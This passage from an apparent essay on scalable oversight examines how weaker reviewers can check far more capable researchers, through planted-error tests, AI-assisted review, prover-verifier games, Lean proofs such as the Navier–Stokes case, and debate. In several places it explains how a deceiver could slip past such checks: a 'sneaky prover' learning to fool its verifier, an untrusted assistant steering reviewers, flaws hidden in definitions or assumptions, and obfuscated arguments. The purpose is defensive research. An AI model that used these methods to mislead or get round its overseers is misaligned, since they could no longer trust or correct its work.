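These counts may understate how often reviewers would stop bad work. One reviewer in the eight-error experiment later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable, and offered more detail if the editors wanted it. That was enough for an editor to reject the paper, but the experimenters could count only three errors. An overseer who cares about catching a single hidden flaw should plant only one per document, so that a reviewer can't reject the work for another planted error and stop reading.

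*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar test at a major machine-learning conference in which reviewers did far worse, with only one of 79 human reviews identifying an inserted flaw. If d were that low, an overseer who examined a fifth of the work would need a penalty almost 400 times the gain. The result may reflect the particular flaw more than reviewers in general, but it makes 30 percent seem optimistic for subtle errors. Referees are usually busy volunteers, though, and professional reviewers with weeks to spend on each piece might do much better.

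### Why detection should fall as the capability gap grows

Enhanced researchers would correct many of the mistakes an ordinary referee could find, so the flaws left in their work would be harder to spot than the ones in these trials.

Reviewers would also understand less of what they read. Suppose they can follow 60 percent of the steps in an argument and notice 30 percent of the flaws in those steps. They would catch 18 percent of flaws that fall at random, but almost none that a researcher places in the steps they can't follow. A reviewer who gets lost in a famously brilliant person's argument may also assume the confusion is their own fault and keep quiet.

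Nobody has measured this decline with enhanced people, but Engels and colleagues found a similar one among AI models in their games. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) kept the work the same and varied the reviewer. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewing systems. Given the same one-sentence instruction, three leading models found 61, 37 and 12 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Two much smaller models found less than 3 percent in either field, although their developers had trained them for reviewing. Most systems also found fewer subtle errors than blatant ones. These results are decent evidence that detection depends heavily on the reviewer's ability, but they can't be used to predict what share of errors an ordinary scientist would find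 in the work of someone 50 IQ points cleverer.

Planted errors won't reveal the decline in reviewers' ability to catch flaws unless the planted errors also get harder to find. An unenhanced tester can plant only flaws that an unenhanced person can think of, so the measured detection rate is best read as an upper limit on the rate for flaws devised by enhanced people. Enhanced researchers from another team could devise harder ones, but the overseer would then have to make sure those researchers didn't warn their colleagues.

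### Can software and weaker AI help?

Ordinary software can do some of the checking. *Artificial Intelligence as a Safeguard for Clinical Scientific Integrity* distinguishes rule-based checkers from language models. Rule-based checkers are more reliable at narrow tasks such as finding inconsistent arithmetic or duplicated text, but they can't judge context. Independent programmers can read the code of a simple checker and confirm that it does what it should.

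Language models can check for a wider range of errors, and they do better with suitable tools. In the experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues, a model that could write and run its own checks found 91 percent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 79 percent for the same model without tools. A system that had to retrieve and read cited papers found 47 percent of the citation errors in those papers, while no other system found more than 27 percent. That system had no advantage on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the other models had already learned that literature in training. The best overall detection rates were 71 percent in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning.

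Those rates are far above the 25 to 33 percent that the medical referees caught, but the comparison is unfair because the errors were different. Zubeldia and colleagues planted objective errors in particular places, such as a flipped sign or a misquoted figure. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error that changed a finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27 percent, and three others caught between 15 and 21 percent. Weaker models may explain part of the difference between the two tests, but AI reviewers also seem to be better at finding slips than broken reasoning. They will therefore probably help an overseer more with honest errors than with sabotage.

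Narrower instructions would probably help both human and AI reviewers. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4, an older language model, struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper but did better when asked to detect errors. It also cites evidence that human reviewers judge each criterion less well when they judge several at once. An overseer could ask one reviewer to check only the calculations and another to check only the assumptions.

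The form of AI help also affects how reviewers use it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. A fact-checking AI judged 87.7 percent of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual people judged 75.1 percent correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

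The experimenters then gave people different kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Individuals were right 69.3 percent of the time without help, and 73.3 percent of the time when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its conclusions. No other form of help produced a significant gain. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. People who saw only the evidence did better than unaided people when the AI was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Adding this evidence-only help to the division of labour raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent.

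Practice changed these results. In a later round, after many participants had gained experience, unaided individuals correctly judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences. Showing them evidence no longer significantly affected their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate on the difficult sentences. Professional reviewers might resemble the practised group, so an overseer should measure the reviewers' detection rate with and without an assistant, and repeat the test as they improve. Checking a sentence against web pages is also much easier than checking original research, where the answer may not be on any page.

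AI help can also make reviewers' errors more alike. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* warns that two reviewers who see the same AI report may repeat each other's mistakes, and suggests giving the report to only one of them. *Fighting Fire with Fire* notes that reviewers who privately consult similar models will also make correlated errors. Banning private AI use would not guarantee independence. In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey of reviewers after a 2026 machine-learning conference, 22.5 percent of those under a complete ban admitted to using a language model.

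An assistant would itself be untrusted if the enhanced researchers had built it or could alter it, or if it were so capable that the overseer had no more reason to trust its aims than theirs. An assistant with no bad aims might still be vulnerable, since *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that AI review systems frequently struggle against deliberate manipulation. Having the assistant show only evidence gives less protection in these cases. The assistant used by Jain and colleagues made honest mistakes, but a disloyal one could choose accurate quotations that pointed to the wrong conclusion.

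The overseer can still use an untrusted assistant to add items to the reviewers' list, as long as it can't remove any. A false alarm then wastes some of the reviewers' time, and they still do their usual review for flaws the assistant misses. But this works only if reviewers stay alert. Suppose the assistant notices 20 percent of flaws, and reviewers rely on it so much that their own rate falls from 30 percent to 10. If the assistant's misses are independent of the reviewers', together they will catch 28 percent, slightly less than the reviewers caught alone. The overseer can test whether reviewers have become less alert by planting errors that the assistant has already missed.

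## Asking for proofs that a weaker checker can verify

In a prover-verifier scheme, the researcher has to justify her claims in a form reviewers can check, so they have much less searching for flaws to do. For some mathematical claims, this works even if she is dishonest and has unlimited ability. For most other work, someone first has to translate the claim into a checkable form, and they can make mistakes in doing so.

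### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Most people can check a finished sudoku in a minute, though solving it may take them an hour. The difference can be far larger. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor a typical product of two 500-digit primes, but the computer can check an answer almost instantly by multiplying the two primes. The checker doesn't need to trust the person who found the primes or know how she did it.

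In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed this idea into the theory of interactive proofs. A prover of unlimited ability tries to convince a verifier with limited time that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions, usually chosen at random. The scheme must be complete, which means that an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, which means that no prover, however clever or dishonest, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

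For example, suppose a researcher claims that she can tell apart two samples that look identical to everyone else. The overseer takes them behind a screen, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks her whether they have changed places. She will always answer correctly if she can see a difference, but if there is none she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the overseer excellent evidence that the samples differ, even though the overseer still can't see the difference.

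Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a verifier with modest computing power can check a huge range of claims this way, including claims about who wins some board games that are too complex for the verifier to analyse alone. Two provers can prove even more if the verifier keeps them apart, and theorists also study debate as a kind of proof system. But all these results are about claims with an exact mathematical meaning, which "This AI system is safe" lacks until somebody defines the system and what counts as safe.

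### Checking a product without doing the multiplication

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, devised one of the simplest randomised checks in the 1970s. Suppose a researcher multiplies two matrices, A and B, and says the product is C. Each matrix is a table of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication by the usual method would take a billion multiplications of individual numbers.

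Freivalds' test avoids most of that work. The overseer tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. This takes about three million steps. The two answers always match if C is correct, and match at most half the time if C is wrong.

To see why, let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some column j. The two answers match only if every entry of D times r is zero. In the row containing d, that entry is equally likely to be s, if toss j came up zero, or s + d, if it came up one, where s depends on the other coin tosses. Since d isn't zero, s and s + d can't both be zero, so at least one result of toss j exposes the error.

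For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the researcher reports 51 in place of 50. With the list (0, 1), the overseer gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C. The overseer would also catch the error with (1, 1), but would miss it with (0, 0) or (1, 0).

Twenty rounds with fresh lists miss a wrong product less than once in a million times and take about 6 percent of the work of repeating the multiplication. If only one of the million entries were wrong, recomputing twenty entries chosen at random would find it once in 50,000 times. Freivalds' test does better because even a single wrong entry changes the result for at least half of all possible lists. The researcher therefore gains nothing by choosing where to hide the error, and the overseer knows the detection rate without planting errors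 to measure it. The overseer must toss the coins after the researcher hands over C, because if she knew the lists beforehand, she could alter C in ways they would miss.

Ordinary arguments don't spread their errors out like this. If one step in a 200-step argument is wrong, a reviewer who checks twenty steps at random has a 10 percent chance of finding it. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows that anyone with a fully formal proof can rewrite it so that checking a few random places will probably expose a false claim. The rewritten proof would be useless to a human reader, and the theorem doesn't help with arguments that nobody can formalise.

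### When the checker makes mistakes

The classical theory assumes a verifier who never makes mistakes, but human reviewers often do. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what a fallible person can conclude from checking a language model's claims. Its results would apply equally to an enhanced researcher, because they hold for a prover of any ability, even one that lies.

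In their protocol, the claim stays fixed. In each round, the reviewer chooses a check and the prover supplies the details. Each passed check adds evidence, and the reviewer accepts the claim once the evidence crosses a threshold set in advance. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim whatever the prover replies, so answers that merely clarify the argument don't count.

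Zhang and colleagues point out that each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through but also gives a true one another chance to fail. Suppose a reviewer running Freivalds' test misreports the result of 5 percent of checks, at random:

| Rounds | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 36% |

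The reviewer's mistakes barely help a dishonest researcher, but over twenty rounds they lead the overseer to reject nearly two thirds of the honest work. Fixing this takes little extra work. If a second person repeats every failed check with the same list, and the overseer rejects the product only when both report a mismatch, the overseer will accept about 95 percent of correct products and only about one in 170,000 wrong ones, provided that the two people's mistakes are independent.

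Zhang and colleagues also show that several small checks can succeed where a person could not reliably do one large check. But they cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested their own approach only with language models in both roles, so an overseer would have to measure its own reviewers' error rates.

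### The cost of being legible

Most reasoning doesn't come with a ready-made test, so AI researchers have tried training models to reason in ways that are easy to check. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games for this in 2021, using questions with yes-or-no answers. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied the method to school mathematics problems. They rewarded a prover model for convincing a smaller verifier model, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. They trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then repeated the cycle.

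They also gave the solutions to human raters who had little time. As training went on, the raters became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The first result is the reason to want legible work, but the second should worry an overseer, because practicing against a checker also makes a deceiver better at deceiving.

Training for legibility also lowered accuracy. The model that Kirchner and colleagues trained to be checkable solved 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for one trained only to be correct. They called the difference a legibility tax.

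Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed using one model to solve a problem and another to make the solution checkable. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution in a checkable form and must keep the solver's answer, even a wrong one, leaving the verifier to catch the error. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right, the translated solutions got 56.9 percent, and a single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The translations became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check.

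### What could replace training

Nobody can put a researcher through thousands of rounds of reward and correction, but an employer can set rules, decide what to pay for and divide up the work. These substitutes are untested on people far more capable than their checkers, so the case for them rests on common sense and an analogy with the AI experiments.

A required format is the easiest measure to introduce. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has long urged mathematicians to write proofs as numbered steps, each broken into smaller ones and each naming the facts it depends on. An overseer could require this format, with a complete list of assumptions at the front, and send back any step that a reviewer can't follow. The researcher would then have to split the step until the reviewer could follow it, so she couldn't dismiss confusion as the reviewer's problem.

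Pay is trickier, because a bonus for convincing reviewers would reward salesmanship. The overseer could instead base the enhanced worker's pay on the difference between how often reviewers accept her sound work and how often they accept the same work after a rival has planted a flaw in it. If reviewers accept 90 percent of her sound reports and 70 percent of the flawed ones, she scores 20 points. She would score zero if she wrote so persuasively that they accepted everything, and 50 if she wrote so plainly that they accepted 85 percent of the sound reports and 35 percent of the flawed ones. The rival would act as the sneaky prover, and the overseer would have to keep the flawed versions out of use.

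The human counterpart of the translator is a second person who writes the explanation. The best candidate might be between the researcher and the reviewers in ability, and would have to answer the reviewers' questions without the researcher's help. The researcher could then work in her own shorthand, and the overseer would commission explanations only for results that someone wants to use.

Kim and Lee could check their translator's faithfulness by comparing two final answers, but that check won't work here because a research argument has no final answer. An explainer trying to help may fix a gap in the original without saying so, and reviewers would then approve an argument the researcher never made. Much the same thing has already happened with computer-checked mathematics.

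### Proof assistants

Lean is the best-known proof assistant, a type of program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. An author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Authors can leave gaps with a placeholder called "sorry", but the software flags them, and it can list any extra axioms the author has added.

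An overseer can check a proof by running Lean on its own computer. Lean's kernel applies the same rules whether the author is brilliant, malicious or an AI system, so the overseer can ignore who wrote the proof. The overseer still has to trust the kernel, the computer and its own reading of the theorem, but other programmers can write separate kernels to re-check the first one's results.

Formal proofs were excruciatingly tedious to write until very recently, as Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. AI systems now do much of that work, and an overseer could even use an untrusted one, because the kernel would reject any invalid step.

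### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For an incompressible fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, pushed by an outside force f, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p = f.

For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

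On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased AI model had found a flow that blows up. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 AI agents working at once and reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and check a proof in Lean. OpenAI released the Lean code and a 166-page manuscript.

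OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts at rest and forms a vortex that spins faster as it shrinks. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if the author may choose the force f afterwards to balance them. The difficulty is to make the speed become infinite while the force stays smooth. The separate terms in the equations become infinite, so they have to cancel almost perfectly. The proof adds small oscillating pulses around the vortex, and their combined effect removes the part of the force that would otherwise become infinite.

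An outsider can check a few pieces of this proof. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the vortex core has a volume of order τ^(3/2 − h) and a speed of order τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. Its energy is of order volume times speed squared, or τ^(1/2 − 3h). This shrinks to zero as τ does, so the speed can become infinite without infinite energy. The other 160 or so pages are much harder to check.

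The Lean check quickly convinced many experts. Quanta Magazine reported that it gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), published two days after the release, said only that the problem may have been resolved. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. Its prize rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

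Confidence in the theorem didn't bring much understanding of its proof. At a Royal Society meeting in late October, many mathematicians criticised how AI companies were presenting their results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes the companies' recent papers as almost impenetrable and says that mathematicians had been trying to follow the Navier–Stokes argument since its release. OpenAI made some effort to explain the argument, opening the manuscript with more than twenty pages of physical description and outline. But mathematicians value proofs largely for methods they can reuse, which a Lean certificate doesn't provide.

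In early October, a few weeks before that meeting, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) also showed that the two proofs differ, by comparing passages of the manuscript with the Lean code. In one passage, the manuscript bounds a function's derivatives using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different method.

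Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean's approval doesn't show whether the written proof is right, and they say explicitly that they aren't claiming it is wrong. They use a school-level example to show how a flawed proof can lead to a Lean proof that passes. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a bad proof of this, based on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. It returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took this as approval of the original argument would have been misled. If the process stops as soon as Lean accepts something, nothing ensures that the Lean proof will preserve the author's mistakes or her good ideas.

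They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers all possible texts, and people can still compare one manuscript with one file, as they themselves did with help from an AI model. In practice, the theorem seems little affected. *Hindustan Times* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

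Such a mismatch may not matter to an overseer who needs only the final theorem, but it does matter if the overseer's engineers use an intermediate result. Suppose the enhanced researchers claim in their paper that their controller tolerates sensor delays of five milliseconds, but prove it in Lean only for four. The main theorem could still be true, but an engineer who relied on the five-millisecond figure would build something nobody had verified.

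### Did it solve the right problem?

Clay's official statement lists four results that would win the prize. Two are proofs that smooth flows stay smooth, and two are proofs that they can break down, with an outside force allowed. OpenAI's proof uses such a force. Most specialists had been thinking about a fluid without one, as Howlett (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the most important problem wasn't. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the forcing approach, replied in effect that every known fluid is under some force, so including one makes sense.

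Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that its method can't be extended to the unforced case. Howlett describes the model as exploiting a loophole. That seems a little unfair, since OpenAI says it assigned the different official versions to separate groups of agents, and the agents solved one of them. The official wording had differed from what specialists cared about since 2000.

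The unforced problem may not stay open for long. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. As of late November they hadn't released a data file needed to check a key step, so outsiders couldn't fully verify the claim. Buckmaster had earlier alleged that OpenAI took up the forced problem after hearing of the pair's work on related equations. OpenAI denies having used that work. Such a dispute would matter to an overseer who pays researchers for their discoveries, and a proof assistant can't help resolve it.

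### A human proof that experts couldn't settle

The abc conjecture shows how badly things can go without a formal proof. It concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. R is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. It is usually larger than c, but not always. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so R is 6. The conjecture says that for any power above 1, only finitely many cases have c larger than R raised to that power.

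Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers in 2012 that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They ran to more than 500 pages and used a theory he had developed largely alone, and few people could follow them. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading German mathematicians, spent about a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him and concluded that a crucial step in the third paper didn't hold up. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by oversimplifying it. A Kyoto journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in that decision.

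Publication changed few minds. In late 2025, Mochizuki's supporters considered the conjecture proved, but most number theorists outside his circle still did not.

An overseer could easily face the same standoff. A very able researcher says the critics haven't understood, the critics say there is nothing to understand, and outsiders can only judge by reputation. Scholze is a Fields medallist, so a lack of talent among the reviewers is unlikely to explain the deadlock, and a large capability gap would make it worse. Requiring the author to formalise any disputed step would put the burden on the person making the claim. In 2025, Mochizuki himself supported using Lean.

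### What a verified proof leaves open

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that the statement means what they think it does. A committee of five outside physicists recently did this for another OpenAI proof, which resolves half of the Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code correspond to the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

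The author may not understand the proof either. On 20 November, Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that he admitted he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. An overseer would have learned far less from questioning Alpöge alone than from this certification.

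These problems had official wordings that mathematicians had studied for decades. A theorem about an AI controller would have a new statement with many new definitions, and a researcher could hide a flaw in that statement with less risk of being caught than if she hid it in the proof. She might define "safe" so loosely that it includes a controller that has switched itself off. Or the theorem's assumptions might contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept the theorem even though it applied to no possible machine.

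Overseers can test for both faults by asking for a Lean-checked example that meets every assumption, which rules out a contradiction among them, and for proofs that the definition of safety excludes several plainly unsafe controllers. They should also write the formal statement themselves before the researchers start. If two trusted people write it separately, Lean can check a proof that their versions are equivalent, and a failure to find one would point to a difference worth looking into.

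No proof can show that its assumptions hold in the real world. It may assume that sensors report within four milliseconds, that the hardware never miscalculates, or that the AI system can affect the world only through the channels the controller watches. Engineers can measure the sensor delay, but they would find it much harder to establish that a more intelligent system has no other way to affect the world.

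A theorem's relevance is even harder to judge. Fluid specialists could see at once that the forced version was less interesting, because they had worked on these equations for years and knew what they wanted from them. People choosing a theorem about superintelligent AI would have no such experience. They would probably have to ask the enhanced researchers which properties matter, and then judge an answer that no proof assistant can check.

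## Debate between enhanced experts before an unenhanced judge

A proof assistant can't settle some questions, such as whether results from small AI models will hold for a superintelligent system. The overseer then has to weigh arguments, and an enhanced researcher might make a wrong argument convincing. In a debate, a second enhanced researcher earns a reward for exposing the flaws in that argument. The judge doesn't need to be as able as either expert if they can reduce their dispute to something an ordinary person can check.

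### How a debate would run

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training AI systems, but people could follow the same procedure. The overseer asks a question, and two experts commit to opposite answers. They take turns making short statements, each attacking a weak point in the other's last statement. The dispute narrows until it depends on a single step that the judge can check, and the judge picks a winner after checking it. One expert's gain is the other's loss.

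One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge can't count them all. Alice has to split her total into 41,538 primes below 500,000 and 36,961 above it. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that range in half, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime. The judge can settle that with a calculator, and until then only has to do addition. The true total is 78,498, so Alice loses if Bob picks a half with a wrong count each time.

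Debates can be short because the judge follows only one branch of the argument. This works only if the debaters can't change the subject when they are losing. In a dispute over a long proof, for example, Bob has to name the first mistaken step. If he names step 40, he accepts steps 1 to 39, and the judge only has to decide whether step 40 follows from them. Sometimes the judge can do this without understanding the terms, just as anyone can see that if every X is a Y and this is an X, then this is a Y.

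Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues tested this on a toy problem in which two AI players argued over which handwritten digit a hidden image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a simple AI judge. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the players, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4 percent if the liar could adapt the lie during the game. An overseer should therefore get both experts' answers in writing before the debate starts.

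### What the theory promises

To study debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a computer program H that runs in a reasonable time. If Alice is the only expert, she can convince H of anything that has a short, checkable proof. If Bob may answer her statement x with a reply y, then for a question q she can be sure of winning only if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

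Each additional round adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition and lets the judge settle harder questions. If longer questions can have longer debates, within limits, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir's interactive proofs cover the same class.

The theorem assumes that both debaters always make the best possible statement, however much computation that takes. It also assumes that the judge never misapplies the rules and that the question has an exact meaning. None of these assumptions would hold if humans debated and judged a question about superintelligent AI. Irving and colleagues describe the result as only an analogy, and say that experiments are needed to find out whether people are good enough judges.

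Later work relaxed the assumption of unlimited computation. An honest expert might know that a claim is false but need centuries of calculation to prove it in a debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that the honest side can expect to win with limited computation, even against an opponent with far more. This is encouraging for an overseer whose honest expert is a little less able than the dishonest one. But the guarantee applies to well-defined computations, and most research arguments aren't written as computations.

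Judges' time also matters, since nobody could read everything two enhanced researchers might say in a year. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any problem debate can settle can be settled by a debate in which the number of places the judge checks in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. A problem a million characters long would need roughly twice as many checks as one a thousand characters long.

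### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Suppose an inventor presents a design for a perpetual motion machine, with a thousand pages of calculations. A physicist knows the machine can't work, because it would violate conservation of energy, but can't find the mistake in the calculations. The inventor may not know where it is either. If the judge has never heard of conservation of energy, the physicist will lose a debate that requires naming the first mistaken step.

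*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had run debates between people, mostly on physics questions with surprising answers, and kept improving the rules to stop dishonest debaters from getting away with tricks. They found that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments, and they had no fix for the problem.

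No simple rule for the judge solves this. If one of a thousand steps is wrong and Bob can only guess which, he has a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming it. A judge who believes any argument that Bob can't fault will therefore believe almost every argument of this kind. If the judge instead rejects all long arguments, the honest ones will be rejected too, and enhanced researchers would presumably need long arguments for many of their best results. Cross-examining Alice won't help if she doesn't know where the mistake is.

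Breaking an argument into smaller parts can make the problem worse. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation short enough for an AI system to follow may be far too long when written out in steps a person can judge. The debaters can then explore only a small part of it, and an expert who knows that the whole is wrong may not know which part to explore.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim instead of having to find a false one. Alice then has to pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that the judge can check.

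Suppose Alice's argument has a thousand steps that must all be true. If Bob gives each step a 99.5 percent chance of being true and treats the steps as independent, the chance that they are all true is less than 1 percent. He can therefore reject her conclusion without naming a false step. If Alice doesn't know which step is false either, she will struggle to show that any of his estimates is wrong.

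Bob can also use this tactic against an honest argument. If all thousand steps are true, each of his estimates is too low by only half a percentage point, which a human judge could hardly detect. The paper proves that an honest prover can win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument with several independent lines of support can be stable, because each line could be a little weaker without much effect. A long argument whose conclusion depends on every step usually isn't stable, so the proof doesn't cover it. Overseers who used this method would be harder to fool but might have to reject some correct work, much as they do when they insist on formal proofs.

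### People arguing before people

The best evidence on human experts comes from Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a hard question about it. The judge never saw the story, but could ask questions and read short quotations that the software had verified. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue the debate.

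The experimenters also ran consultancies, in which the judge questioned a single expert who had to argue for one assigned answer, right or wrong. Judges chose the correct answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies averaged 4. By the end of the debates, debaters had revealed only 3.5 percent of the story. Some questions were ambiguous, and the experimenters estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5 percent.

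Consultancy failed mainly when the expert was lying. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40 percent of the time, and in about half of all consultancies where judges reached the wrong answer, they never extracted the key evidence. An overseer who relies on one enhanced adviser is in the same position as these judges.

The experimenters also tried GPT-4, which argued much less skilfully than the students. With GPT-4, judges were right 78 percent of the time in debates and 80 percent in consultancies. With the students, accuracy was 6 points higher in debates and 6 points lower in consultancies. If this pattern held for still more skilled experts, debate would become more useful as the capability gap grew. But neither difference was statistically significant, and GPT-4 may have been bad at lying because its developers trained it to be honest.

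Better debaters might have prevented some of the judges' mistakes. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. But in 38 percent, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, which better debaters wouldn't necessarily prevent. Michael and colleagues point out that dishonest debaters would also improve with skill, and that the ones in their study may have missed strategies that could have beaten the judges. They saw little sign of obfuscated arguments, perhaps because a quotation could settle most disputes about a story.

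Two earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, published in 2022, found no significant benefit from debate on questions from the same collection. Their debaters wrote one argument each, or an argument and one reply, and the judge couldn't ask questions. The judges also had 90 seconds to skim the passage, so they may have paid less attention to the debaters. We can't tell which of these differences explains the contrast. The null results suggest that an overseer shouldn't expect much from reading one memo from each side.

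### AI debaters before human judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) repeated the story experiment with stronger AI debaters. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent after a consultancy and 88 percent after a debate. The experimenters had trained 30 people and kept as judges the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations.

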